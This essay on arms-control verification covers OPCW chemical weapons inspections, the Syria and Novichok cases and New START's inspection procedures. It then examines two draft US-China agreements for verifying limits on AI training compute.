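Inspectors account for chemical weapons much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. They check the inventory, secure the store, confirm which agent the munitions contain and monitor the destruction continuously, then reconcile the figures until everything declared has been destroyed. Russia, Libya and the United States all missed the final deadline of April 2012, and the Council responded with new schedules, regular reports and visits instead of sanctions. Trapp counts this as one of its successes. In July 2023, 11 years late, the United States destroyed the last of its stock, which was also the last that any member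 had declared. Inspectors verified the destruction of the entire declared total of more than 72,000 tonnes.

Industry is harder to check, because many of the chemicals that go into weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and ink. The convention sorts the most worrying ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely. Plants that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals must declare it and accept inspections. Trapp describes this system as closer to risk assessment and spot checks than to nuclear bookkeeping. By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections of all kinds.

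The Convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, whether or not it appears in the treaty's schedules, and even if it was invented after they were written. On routine visits, however, inspectors look for listed chemicals at declared sites. The negotiators added the challenge inspection to cover everything else.

### A challenge hour by hour

The right to request a challenge inspection comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article. A member sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The request names the country, the site and the suspected violation, and gives the information behind the suspicion, but the member does not have to prove the violation.

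The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Under this "red light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, which takes 31 votes out of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and an absence has the same effect as a vote to go ahead. If both states sit on the Council, the inspection will therefore proceed if nine other members are absent.

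The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable, which starts when the inspection team reaches its point of entry, usually an airport.

| Hours after arrival | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before, at the latest | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
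| 24 | Last moment for the host to propose a different perimeter |
| 36 | The team is at the perimeter and takes over the watch on the exits |
| 108 | Last moment for the host to let the team inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends, if it began at the last moment and ran for the full 84 hours |

The two sides negotiate the perimeter between hours 36 and 108. The accuser draws a line around the site, at least ten metres outside any building. The host can propose a different line, but it has to enclose all of the original. A host might want a larger area, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which records a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries simulated a challenge inspection. A wider line keeps inspectors further from a sensitive building while they wait, and gives the host more places to hide whatever it takes out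 of that building. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the perimeter, the host's line stands.

Meanwhile the inspectors try to stop evidence from leaving. They photograph and log traffic, and can sample air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can also inspect departing vehicles, but not people or private cars, so a manager could drive home with the laboratory notebooks. In one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left at once during a shift change, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Until the team reaches the perimeter, only the host watches the exits. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this arrangement worthless.

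Once inside, the team works round the clock. Chemical analysis is slow, and the OPCW estimated that inspectors could process only five to seven samples on site. The inspectors would have to collect these samples in roughly the first 36 hours to be sure of having results before they left.

For most declared sites, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours. The 108-hour limit is therefore mainly a concession to hosts of undeclared sites, where a violator is more likely to be hiding something. With the 12 hours' notice, these hosts have up to five days to clean up. That is much less than the 24 days in the Iran deal but far more than Iraq had under UNSCOM, whose inspectors could arrive unannounced.

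### Managed access at an imaginary factory

Suppose an insecticide maker has invented a catalyst that halves its costs, but has not patented it because a patent would publish the design. Another country suspects that the hall containing the catalyst is also used to make nerve agent, and requests a challenge inspection.

The inspectors need to know whether anyone is making nerve agent in the hall, but not how the catalyst works. Under managed access, the company can put a sheet over the catalyst unit, clear recipes from the desks and log off the computers that control the process. The inspectors can still look at the tanks, pipes, ventilation and waste drains, and can ask for invoices to check whether the raw materials delivered match the insecticide shipped. The host can ask them to test samples only for listed weapons chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the analysis does not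 reveal the recipe.

The sheet could conceal a small reactor, so the host has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever is behind it is unrelated to the suspected violation. The host might lift one corner, or let one inspector look behind the sheet while the others wait at the door. If the inspectors are still unsatisfied, they record in their report how much access they got.

British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's secret sites concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. But managed access mainly benefits the host, and Tucker warns against assuming it can resolve every conflict between secrecy and inspection. The OPCW's analysis software had five levels of "blinding", and at the highest it reported only whether a sample contained a Schedule 1 chemical, without identifying the chemical. The software would not report a new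 nerve agent that wasn't on any list.

A host can also offer random access, as the fictional country in the workshop did. It let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by lot. If only one room contained the illegal work, the inspectors had a two-in-three chance of missing it.

Random choice works much better in a row of identical storage bunkers. If five of 15 bunkers held chemical shells, inspectors who opened five at random would find shells 92 per cent of the time. Some of the experts thought the team should have walked through the laboratory with all the doors open before choosing its five rooms.

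Managed access would probably be harder in an AI laboratory. The insecticide company can cover its catalyst because inspectors can check for nerve agents without seeing it. An AI company's most valuable secret is likely to be how it trains its models, and a guardian looking for a rival AI project may need to ask about that.

### Why members have not used it

Many governments do not want to risk an inspection that finds nothing. The experts at the workshop thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical shells, because refusing would harm it less than being caught. At best, inspectors would find suspicious gaps. In the fictional case, the host sends all the workers home, has trouble finding keys and refuses to let inspectors sample some drums of waste. When they leave without proof, the host announces that it is innocent and demands compensation.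 Under the real convention, the Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs if it decides the request was abusive.

This fear grows the longer members go without a challenge, because they expect more of the first one. Workshop participants agreed that one or two a year would be healthy, since a routine inspection can end inconclusively without embarrassing anyone. By 2002, five years had passed without a challenge, and several participants doubted that challenges could still be seen as a normal part of the system.

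Another worry is retaliation. A country that demands entry to a rival's military base may soon have to open one of its own. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden suggests that several countries could make a joint request, and expects the Council to block any baseless request made in revenge. A joint request might help, but relying on the Council is too optimistic, because the rule that makes it so hard to block a sincere request applies equally to a vengeful one.

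The need to protect intelligence sources is a good explanation for why some accusations never led to a request. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. Anything it told the Council would have gone to 41 governments and probably leaked. An accuser can avoid this by keeping its request vague and leaving out its sources. It may also send an observer, who can pass details privately to the inspectors, but it must still trust the inspectors, and the host may turn the observer away.

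Instead of demanding an inspection, a member can ask another to explain itself, either directly or through the Council, and expect an answer within ten days. Trapp judges that such cooperative methods worked reasonably well until the war in Syria, if sometimes slowly. Most of the early problems were late declarations and missing laws, and the OPCW avoided calling them violations. When a member suspects weapons work, asking about it warns the suspect. China, Iran and Russia have nevertheless argued that a member must exhaust these steps before it can demand an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and its argument is stronger because the negotiators changed the draft from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible", and the final text says that the duty to consult does not affect the right to a challenge.

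A powerful ally can do more to protect a suspected state after a challenge inspection than before it. Russia could not have stopped a challenge inspection in Syria unless 30 other members of the Executive Council had voted with it. Afterwards, the Council would have needed a two-thirds majority to act on the report, and Russia could have vetoed any action by the UN Security Council. A government that expects no action to follow a finding has less reason to request an inspection.

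### Whether an unused right still deters

John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in 2002 that challenge inspections were partly "a deterrent to would-be violators". The right to request an inspection can deter violations even if nobody uses it. A government that wants a secret nerve agent plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within days, so it may build only what it can dismantle quickly, or build nothing. Governments that are deterred leave no evidence of it, so 29 years without a challenge might even be a sign of success. Several countries, including Britain, India, Brazil and the United States, have run trial inspections, which helps to keep the threat credible.

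How much the right deters depends on two probabilities. Suppose a violator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will request an inspection, and a 30 per cent chance that the inspection would find proof. Its risk of exposure is then:

*0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent*

With these illustrative numbers, perfect inspectors would raise a violator's risk of being caught only to 5 per cent, while members who always acted on their suspicions would raise it to 30 per cent, even if the inspectors stayed imperfect. A violator has good reason to think that a request is unlikely. The United States has accused Iran, Cuba has accused the United States, Britain has accused Russia, and Western governments have accused Syria, but none of them requested a challenge inspection.

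Russia now accuses Ukraine, and *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that Moscow planned to present its evidence at an OPCW meeting in November and was counting on a visit by experts in 2027. A visit so far ahead is presumably not a challenge inspection, since the Director-General must send a challenge team as soon as possible.

The right to request a challenge inspection may well have discouraged some governments from building large chemical weapons factories, but it plainly did not discourage everyone. A guardian's founders would have reason to doubt an inspection power that depends on one government's willingness to accuse another. They could let the guardian request inspections itself, or have certain evidence trigger them automatically.

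### Syria's incomplete declaration

On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, by the American government's count. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and in September President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention. It declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons. The last of that stock had left the country for destruction by late June 2014, during a civil war.

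This was a considerable achievement, but the inspectors knew its limits. One said that they had removed or destroyed everything they knew about, and that their information had come from Syria. According to Greengarden, Julian Tangaere, who led the OPCW mission, said the convention was "all based on trust".

By 2014 there were new reports of gas attacks and growing doubts about Syria's declaration. The Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syrian officials about the gaps, and over the following years Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times. These amendments resembled Iraq's habit of admitting a little more whenever inspectors made new discoveries. In April 2018 the OPCW still could not confirm that the original declaration had been accurate.

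The attacks also continued. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and a chlorine attack on rebel-held Douma in April 2018 killed about 43. Researchers cited by Greengarden documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government.

In September 2013 the Executive Council gave members a stronger tool than a challenge inspection. It told the OPCW to inspect any other site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The Council gave itself no power to stop such an inspection. According to Trapp, nobody ever used this procedure either.

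Instead, the Director-General created a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place. Syria agreed to the mission, as it had to the team that examined its declaration. Trapp thinks that members feared the political risks of a formal challenge, and that a failed one could have damaged the procedure. The mission also suited the problem better in some respects. A challenge inspection examines a particular site, but the most urgent questions in Syria were what had happened in bombed streets and who was responsible. Most of the attacks used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, so finding cylinders of it in a government warehouse would have proved very little.

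The improvised teams had no agreed standard of proof, although members had spent years negotiating rules for challenge inspections, and Syria and Russia attacked the teams' methods and conclusions. The Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to assign blame, so the UN Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to do that in 2015. When the joint team began to blame Syrian forces, Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. The vote restored the power to assign blame, but it split the membership and did not help inspectors find hidden stocks. In April 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights.

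Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. After the Douma attack, American, British and French forces struck three sites, and 76 missiles hit one of them, a research centre at Barzah. The United States knew where the building was, so it could have named it in a request. OPCW teams had already visited Barzah twice under a special Council decision and found nothing wrong, but their first visit was a poor test. The OPCW gave notice on 19 January 2017, Syria postponed the inspection on security grounds, and the team got in more than five weeks later without seeing every area. A challenge inspection would have cut the delay to five days and put inspectors at the exits. It might still have found nothing, and Syria might have refused entry. But a refusal would have been a clear breach of the convention, and requesting an inspection would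 not have ruled out using force later.

The Syrian case also helps to test the explanations for why no state has requested a challenge inspection. Videos and witnesses had made much of the evidence public, so protecting secret sources cannot have been the main obstacle, except perhaps in choosing which building to inspect. Russia could not have blocked an inspection in the Council either. It fits the record better that states feared an inconclusive result, followed by a veto on any serious response.

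After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited scrutiny that the old one had resisted. It is working with inspectors to destroy chemical weapons that Assad's government never declared, according to a report by the state news agency (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, but the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

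The doubts about the declaration were therefore justified. As in Iraq, a change of government gave inspectors an opportunity that years of questioning had not.

The remaining work is short of money. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because of unpaid American contributions. The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria. A large challenge inspection could need some 30 inspectors, so the shortage gives members another reason not to request one, though it cannot explain why nobody did so in previous decades.

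### Novichok and the certificate of destruction

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, in the English city of Salisbury, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. Russia had never declared a Novichok programme. It denies having had one and denies any part in the attack.

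The certificate could be correct without covering Novichok, because inspectors had verified the destruction of what Russia had declared. Routine industrial inspections would not have helped either. Novichok agents were illegal as weapons under the general ban, but they were not in the schedules, so no plant had to declare them by name.

Britain treated the poisoning as a crime. It ran a police investigation, asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, and publicly demanded an explanation from Russia. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme, but Trapp notes that Britain never formally pursued that charge at the OPCW.

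Most of the usual reasons for avoiding a challenge apply here with more force than in Syria. Russia could have retaliated by asking to inspect Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, and could have vetoed any Security Council action. Britain would also have had to name a site. A challenge inspection would have been much better suited to finding a factory than a small laboratory, which could make the tiny quantity of nerve agent an assassin needs and then be cleaned up within the five days' grace. At a military laboratory, some traces might even have an innocent explanation, since the convention allows small-scale work on protection against chemical weapons.

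In November 2019 members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect the following June. Inspectors can now check for them during routine inspections, but only at sites that a member has declared.

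## New START: data exchange between equals

Under the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other, whereas in Iraq, North Korea and Iran an international body inspected a state that had no right to inspect anyone in return. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and allowed each country to send teams to the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections lasted nine years, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

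### What each side had to report

The *New START Treaty* covered long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could have at most:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether in use or not. A launcher is a silo, a mobile launch vehicle or a submarine's launch tube.

The third limit stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

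The warhead total was partly a convention. Bombers' weapons are normally kept in storage, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. This rule was easy to check but left out many weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *The Aftermath* (2026) that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers.

Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of the numbers, types and locations of its weapons. Between these exchanges, each side sent a notification whenever something changed, such as when a new missile left the factory. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports more than 2,300 notifications in a little over a year, or several a day.

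Each side also gave every missile and bomber a permanent serial number and reported it. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a missile stored in a sealed canister had the number on both its first stage and the canister, so inspectors could read it without opening the canister. If they found a number that was missing from the shared database, or that belonged to a missile listed somewhere else, the host had to explain. Anyone with a secret stock of missiles would therefore have had to keep it away from declared bases permanently.

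The treaty also restricted where weapons could be. Land-based launchers in service had to stay at missile bases, spare missiles had to stay at certain kinds of facility, and a spare missile in transit had 30 days to arrive. A long-range missile found anywhere else was a violation, whatever its purpose. A guardian could apply the same rule to chips by requiring any large collection of them to stay at a declared site.

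Finally, the two countries exchanged some telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Telemetry had mattered more under the START treaty of 1991. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, that treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher instead of counting the actual warheads. Each side needed telemetry to check that the number was realistic. New START counted the warheads on individual missiles, so its parties needed less telemetry. They exchanged it for an equal number of launches, at most five a year.

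### Living beside the missile factory

New START dropped one of the most intrusive practices in earlier treaties. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was still assembling at a factory in Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so a closed canister leaving the factory could have held either.

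From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock. They could check any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, and could have a few canisters opened each year. A Soviet team had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile. Neither team could enter the factory it was watching. The inspectors needed to know what came out, and they could learn that at the gate without seeing how missiles were built.

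The INF posts closed in 2001, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START until that treaty expired in December 2009. By then the United States built no mobile missiles, so Russia had no comparable factory to watch and regarded the arrangement as one-sided. Under New START, Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the notice let the United States use its own satellites and other sensors to watch the missile leave.

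### From the airport to the warhead

Each country could make up to ten "Type One" inspections a year at working bases. It could also make up to eight "Type Two" inspections a year at places such as depots, repair works and test ranges, where inspectors checked spare, converted or scrapped weapons. Inspectors counted warheads only on Type One visits.

Suppose an American team wants to check a Russian base with 50 missiles in silos. It lands at an agreed airport and has four hours to tell its escorts which base it has chosen. Starting no more than an hour later, no missile may leave the base, nor may any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Shut silo doors must stay shut, and nobody may start fitting or removing warheads. The Russians then have 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

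During an inspection in Russia, the Russians declare how many warheads each missile carries before the Americans choose a missile to inspect. The Russians therefore commit to 50 warhead counts before they know which one the Americans will check.

Suppose the American inspectors choose a missile declared to carry four warheads. They use a satellite receiver to confirm that they are at the right silo, then watch from within 50 metres as the crew opens it and removes the front section, which holds the warheads. They follow the front section to a building and check that there are no other warheads inside. The Russians may prepare the front section out of sight, but the Americans can watch or seal every exit while they do so.

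The Russians may hide what the warheads look like but not how many there are, so they put a separate cover over each one. This is a narrow form of managed access. The inspectors see the covers beforehand and can measure the rigid ones, presumably to make sure that no cover could hide two warheads. Each inspector may then look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. If there are five covered cones instead of the declared four, the declaration for that missile is false. Afterwards the inspectors can search the building for any warheads that the crew removed before the count.

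The front section may also hold an object that the Russians say is not a warhead. They have to demonstrate this, and may do so with a neutron detector, since plutonium emits neutrons. The escorts first measure the natural background at least 50 metres away. If the average background count is *B*, the object normally passes if its own count is no higher than:

*B* + 4√*B*

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Random counts of this size typically vary by about √*B*, or 10, so a harmless object would almost never fail. The test shows whether the object emits an unusual number of neutrons and reveals almost nothing else about it.

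The negotiators also settled much smaller matters. A team could bring ten flashlights, two pocket calculators and two rolls of adhesive tape. If something looked wrong, inspectors could ask for a photograph, which an escort took with the host's camera.

Disputes still arose, and the two sides took them to a joint commission. The longest-running one concerned American submarines. To stay within the limit of 800 launchers, the United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. Russia could inspect a disabled tube and confirm that it could not launch a missile, but from 2018 it complained that its inspectors could not confirm the change was permanent. Its doubt was justified, because in July 2025 the United States set aside $62 million for work on reopening the tubes, to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire.

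### Why a 65 per cent chance was enough

Suppose five of the 50 missiles carry more warheads than Russia declared. A single random check misses all five with probability 0.9. If ten checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the violation is:

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

The treaty allows ten Type One inspections each year. A state that cheated on this scale would have about a one in three chance of going undetected for one year, a 12 per cent chance for two years and a 4 per cent chance for three. This assumes that the inspectors choose at random and that the host cannot remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive, which is why the base has to freeze movements.

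Real arsenals are larger, and the odds of finding a violation depend on the share of missiles in violation. In March 2022 Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Roughly 450 of them would have been missiles. If five of those 450 had each carried one extra warhead, ten random checks would have had an 11 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five.

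But five warheads are a third of one per cent of 1,550, and would hardly have changed either side's war plans. To exceed the limit by a tenth, Russia would have needed 155 extra warheads. If it had put two extra warheads on each missile, it would have had to falsify the declarations for 78 missiles, and a year's ten checks would have had about an 85 per cent chance of exposing it. Over two years, the chance would have risen to 98 per cent.

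Inspectors were therefore likely to miss a small violation and to catch a large one. This fits Nitze's test, which requires only that inspectors find militarily significant violations in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists expected New START to meet that standard. Each side could also withstand a violation that inspectors missed. A few hidden warheads would not have let Russia destroy the American submarines at sea, so the United States could still have retaliated.

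A guardian could not rely on ten random checks to find a rival AI project that needed only one site. If that site were one of 450 declared data centres, the checks would find it about 2 per cent of the time.

### What satellites added

New START had no challenge inspections, so inspectors could visit only sites that the other country had declared, including some that it had since closed. Each country relied on its national technical means to find missiles that the other had not declared.

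The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors, and from using concealment that stopped the other side from checking compliance with them. It made exceptions for shelters against the weather and for cover or concealment practices at missile bases.

The satellites and the declarations made each other more useful. A satellite image of a missile on a train is hard to interpret on its own, because the owner may have already reported that missile. If the owner has reported that a missile left a certain factory on Tuesday for a certain base, the image either fits the report or contradicts it. Anyone who sends a false report also has to worry about images they don't know exist. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the regime as cheaper and less complex than the one under START, though both regimes combined a detailed database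 with national technical means.

Satellites can count silos, submarines in port and bombers on the ground, but they can't see inside a missile's nose cone. Inspectors could, in effect, but only at declared bases. A missile that never left an undeclared building might have escaped both. But building up a large hidden force would have been very risky, because a cheat would have had to make and transport many missiles without any satellite image contradicting the declarations. Satellites would leave a similar gap for a guardian, since an image can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment but not what the computers are running.

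The ban on interference also made an accidental war less likely. Some of the systems it protected are used to warn of a nuclear attack, and each government could be more confident that the other was not interfering with them.

### How the treaty ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, both sides agreed to the pause. In the second half of 2022, the United States tried to restart inspections, but Russia refused.

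Russia said that sanctions and travel restrictions over the war in Ukraine kept its inspectors out of the United States, so inspections would benefit only the Americans. The State Department replied that the Russians had visas, approved aircraft and clear flight routes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found no public evidence that the United States had turned any inspectors away, which makes the Russian complaint look weak.

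In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits but stopped sending the data and notifications used to check them. The treaty allowed either party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", but Russia did not do so. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that in March Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, unsuccessfully urged his Russian counterpart to return to the treaty.

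The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors from its bases. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls these steps lawful and the Russian suspension "legally invalid". By mid-2023, neither country was following most of the verification rules.

Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. American officials saw no large-scale breach after that. They judged that in 2024 Russia had probably stayed near the limit for months and might at times have gone slightly over it. According to NTI, they said in three consecutive annual reports that they could not confirm Russia was within the limit without inspections.

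The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February, leaving the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

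That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

Ten months after the expiry, no negotiations on a successor had begun. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that his government wants China to be part of any new agreement. On 19 November the leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue of this kind since 2010, with no tangible results. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the meeting could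 be a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect talks soon, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. So far only Lavrov's conditional promise has replaced the treaty, and the United States has no right to send inspectors to check it.

### What each side can still see

Both countries can still learn a good deal about each other's forces. The United States used national technical means, with no inspectors in Russia, to estimate that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024. The two governments also still notify each other of missile launches, according to *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

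Igor Morić of Princeton and a co-author from the Federation of American Scientists propose building on this with an agreement that relies on "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count launchers and follow bombers. The idea is more realistic while relations are this bad because no inspector would need to enter the other country. But it would verify launchers much better than warheads.

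That is a serious gap, because many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles, from 400 to 800, and that Russia could add about 400 to its own. Adding warheads to the American missiles would take considerable time and labour, so satellites might detect some of the activity, but they could not count the warheads under each nose cone.

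Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a broad range. Commanders then plan for the upper end and "probably ask for more stuff". A state can therefore end up in an arms race even if its rival has added no warheads. A guardian that lost access to data centres would have the same reason to assume the worst about them.

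The treaty's protection for satellites has lapsed too. If an early-warning satellite stopped working, analysts could suspect that an attack had begun.

### Inspectors who are also inspected

Each country wrote rules that it would also have to follow. If American negotiators wanted their inspectors to see uncovered warheads, they had to let Russians see American ones. This is probably why the rules were so restrained. Reciprocity also discouraged abuse, because an American team that overstepped in Russia could expect a Russian team to do the same in the United States, a protection Iraq did not have against UNSCOM.

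Reciprocity was also the main means of enforcement, since New START had no council that could impose sanctions. A country that refused inspectors risked giving up its own access to the other side's bases, which was a real loss while both valued what they learned. In 2011 each country carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the visits helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces, and vice versa.

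The treaty gave both sides equal rights, but Russia probably had less to lose when the inspections ended, because American budgets and congressional hearings already reveal a lot about the country's nuclear forces. By 2023 Russia also seems to have cared more about putting pressure on the United States over Ukraine than about the treaty's benefits. The American countermeasures removed much of what Russia still gained from the treaty, but Russia did not resume participation, and by then neither side had much cooperation left to withhold.

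Either country could end the arrangement, which gave each some power over how the other conducted inspections. People under a guardian that is not itself inspected would have no such power unless its founders gave them some other way to refuse.

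## Two draft inspection regimes for AI

Two groups of researchers have designed agreements under which the United States and China would inspect each other's AI chips, much as the United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles. Neither government has adopted either design. Both designs rely on human inspectors, so any lessons for an AI guardian are inferences.

The first is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that has long warned that a superintelligence could kill everyone. The second is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagine a deal in 2029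 that delays superintelligence until 2040. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, gives an unofficial account of the inspection scheme.

### MIRI's ceiling on training

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the FLOP:

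- A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance. The developer hands over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- The treaty bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

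The draft deliberately sets a low ceiling to leave a margin for error, because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't directly observe how many FLOP the chips perform. The draft measures all AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

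Each country has 120 days to submit a register listing the location, type, number and connections of these chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until officials have witnessed their destruction. Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons in 1991 shows why this rule matters.

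### Checking what the chips are doing

A correct register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference). The draft allows inference, so inspectors have to distinguish it from training. They can stay on site, install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and require the operator to declare each job. If they can't verify what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch those chips off.

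Inspectors can also rerun declared jobs and compare the results. Suppose they rerun one job in a thousand, chosen at random, and an operator has disguised 5,000 pieces of a banned training run as ordinary work. If a rerun always exposes a disguised job, the chance that inspectors miss all 5,000 is:

*0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent*

Random checks work much better for AI training than they did for missile warheads, because anyone hiding a large training run has to falsify an enormous number of records.

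Another method is to slow the cables between chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, sharing one full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take over a day. Training normally needs a great many updates.

But developers are learning to train with less communication. One method compresses each update about 146-fold and sends it only once every 30 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the chips compute for five minutes, then spend about 46 minutes sending the result. Training would be roughly ten times slower, which would hinder cheating but not prevent it. Developers have demonstrated the method only on a much smaller model, so nobody knows how well it would work at the largest scale.

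### How the draft looks for undeclared chips

Large sites are the easiest to find, and they are the most urgent because they could finish a banned run soonest. The draft's timetable for registering them follows from this, on the assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed.

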